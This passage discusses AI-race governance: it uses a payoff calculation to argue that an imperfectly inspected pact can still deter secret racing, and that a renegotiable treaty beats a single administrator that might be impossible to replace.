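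A pact can stop a race even if inspections are imperfect. In the earlier table, if B holds back while A races in secret, A gets 4 if inspectors miss it and 1 if they catch it in time for B to race too. With a 50% chance of being caught, A can expect 2.5 from racing, less than the 3 it gets by holding back. Racing is the better choice for A only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. This assumes that A believes the figures and that B can still catch up after inspectors detect A's racing. The second assumption may be too optimistic if AI progress is very fast.

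On this evidence, the pact looks better than a single administrator because people can repair it when it fails. If a treaty collapses, the powers can negotiate another, provided they have avoided a catastrophic war. A single administrator with a bad objective might be impossible to replace. The case for one would be much stronger if a handful of people anywhere could kill most of humanity, since a lapse in one region could then be enough to allow it. Even so, the powers could first try stricter joint inspections, which they could still revise.

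Rival powers should agree on a pact before anyone knows who will win, because a power that expects to dominate within a few years has little reason to accept limits, and its rivals have little reason to believe its promises. Bessent already thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".
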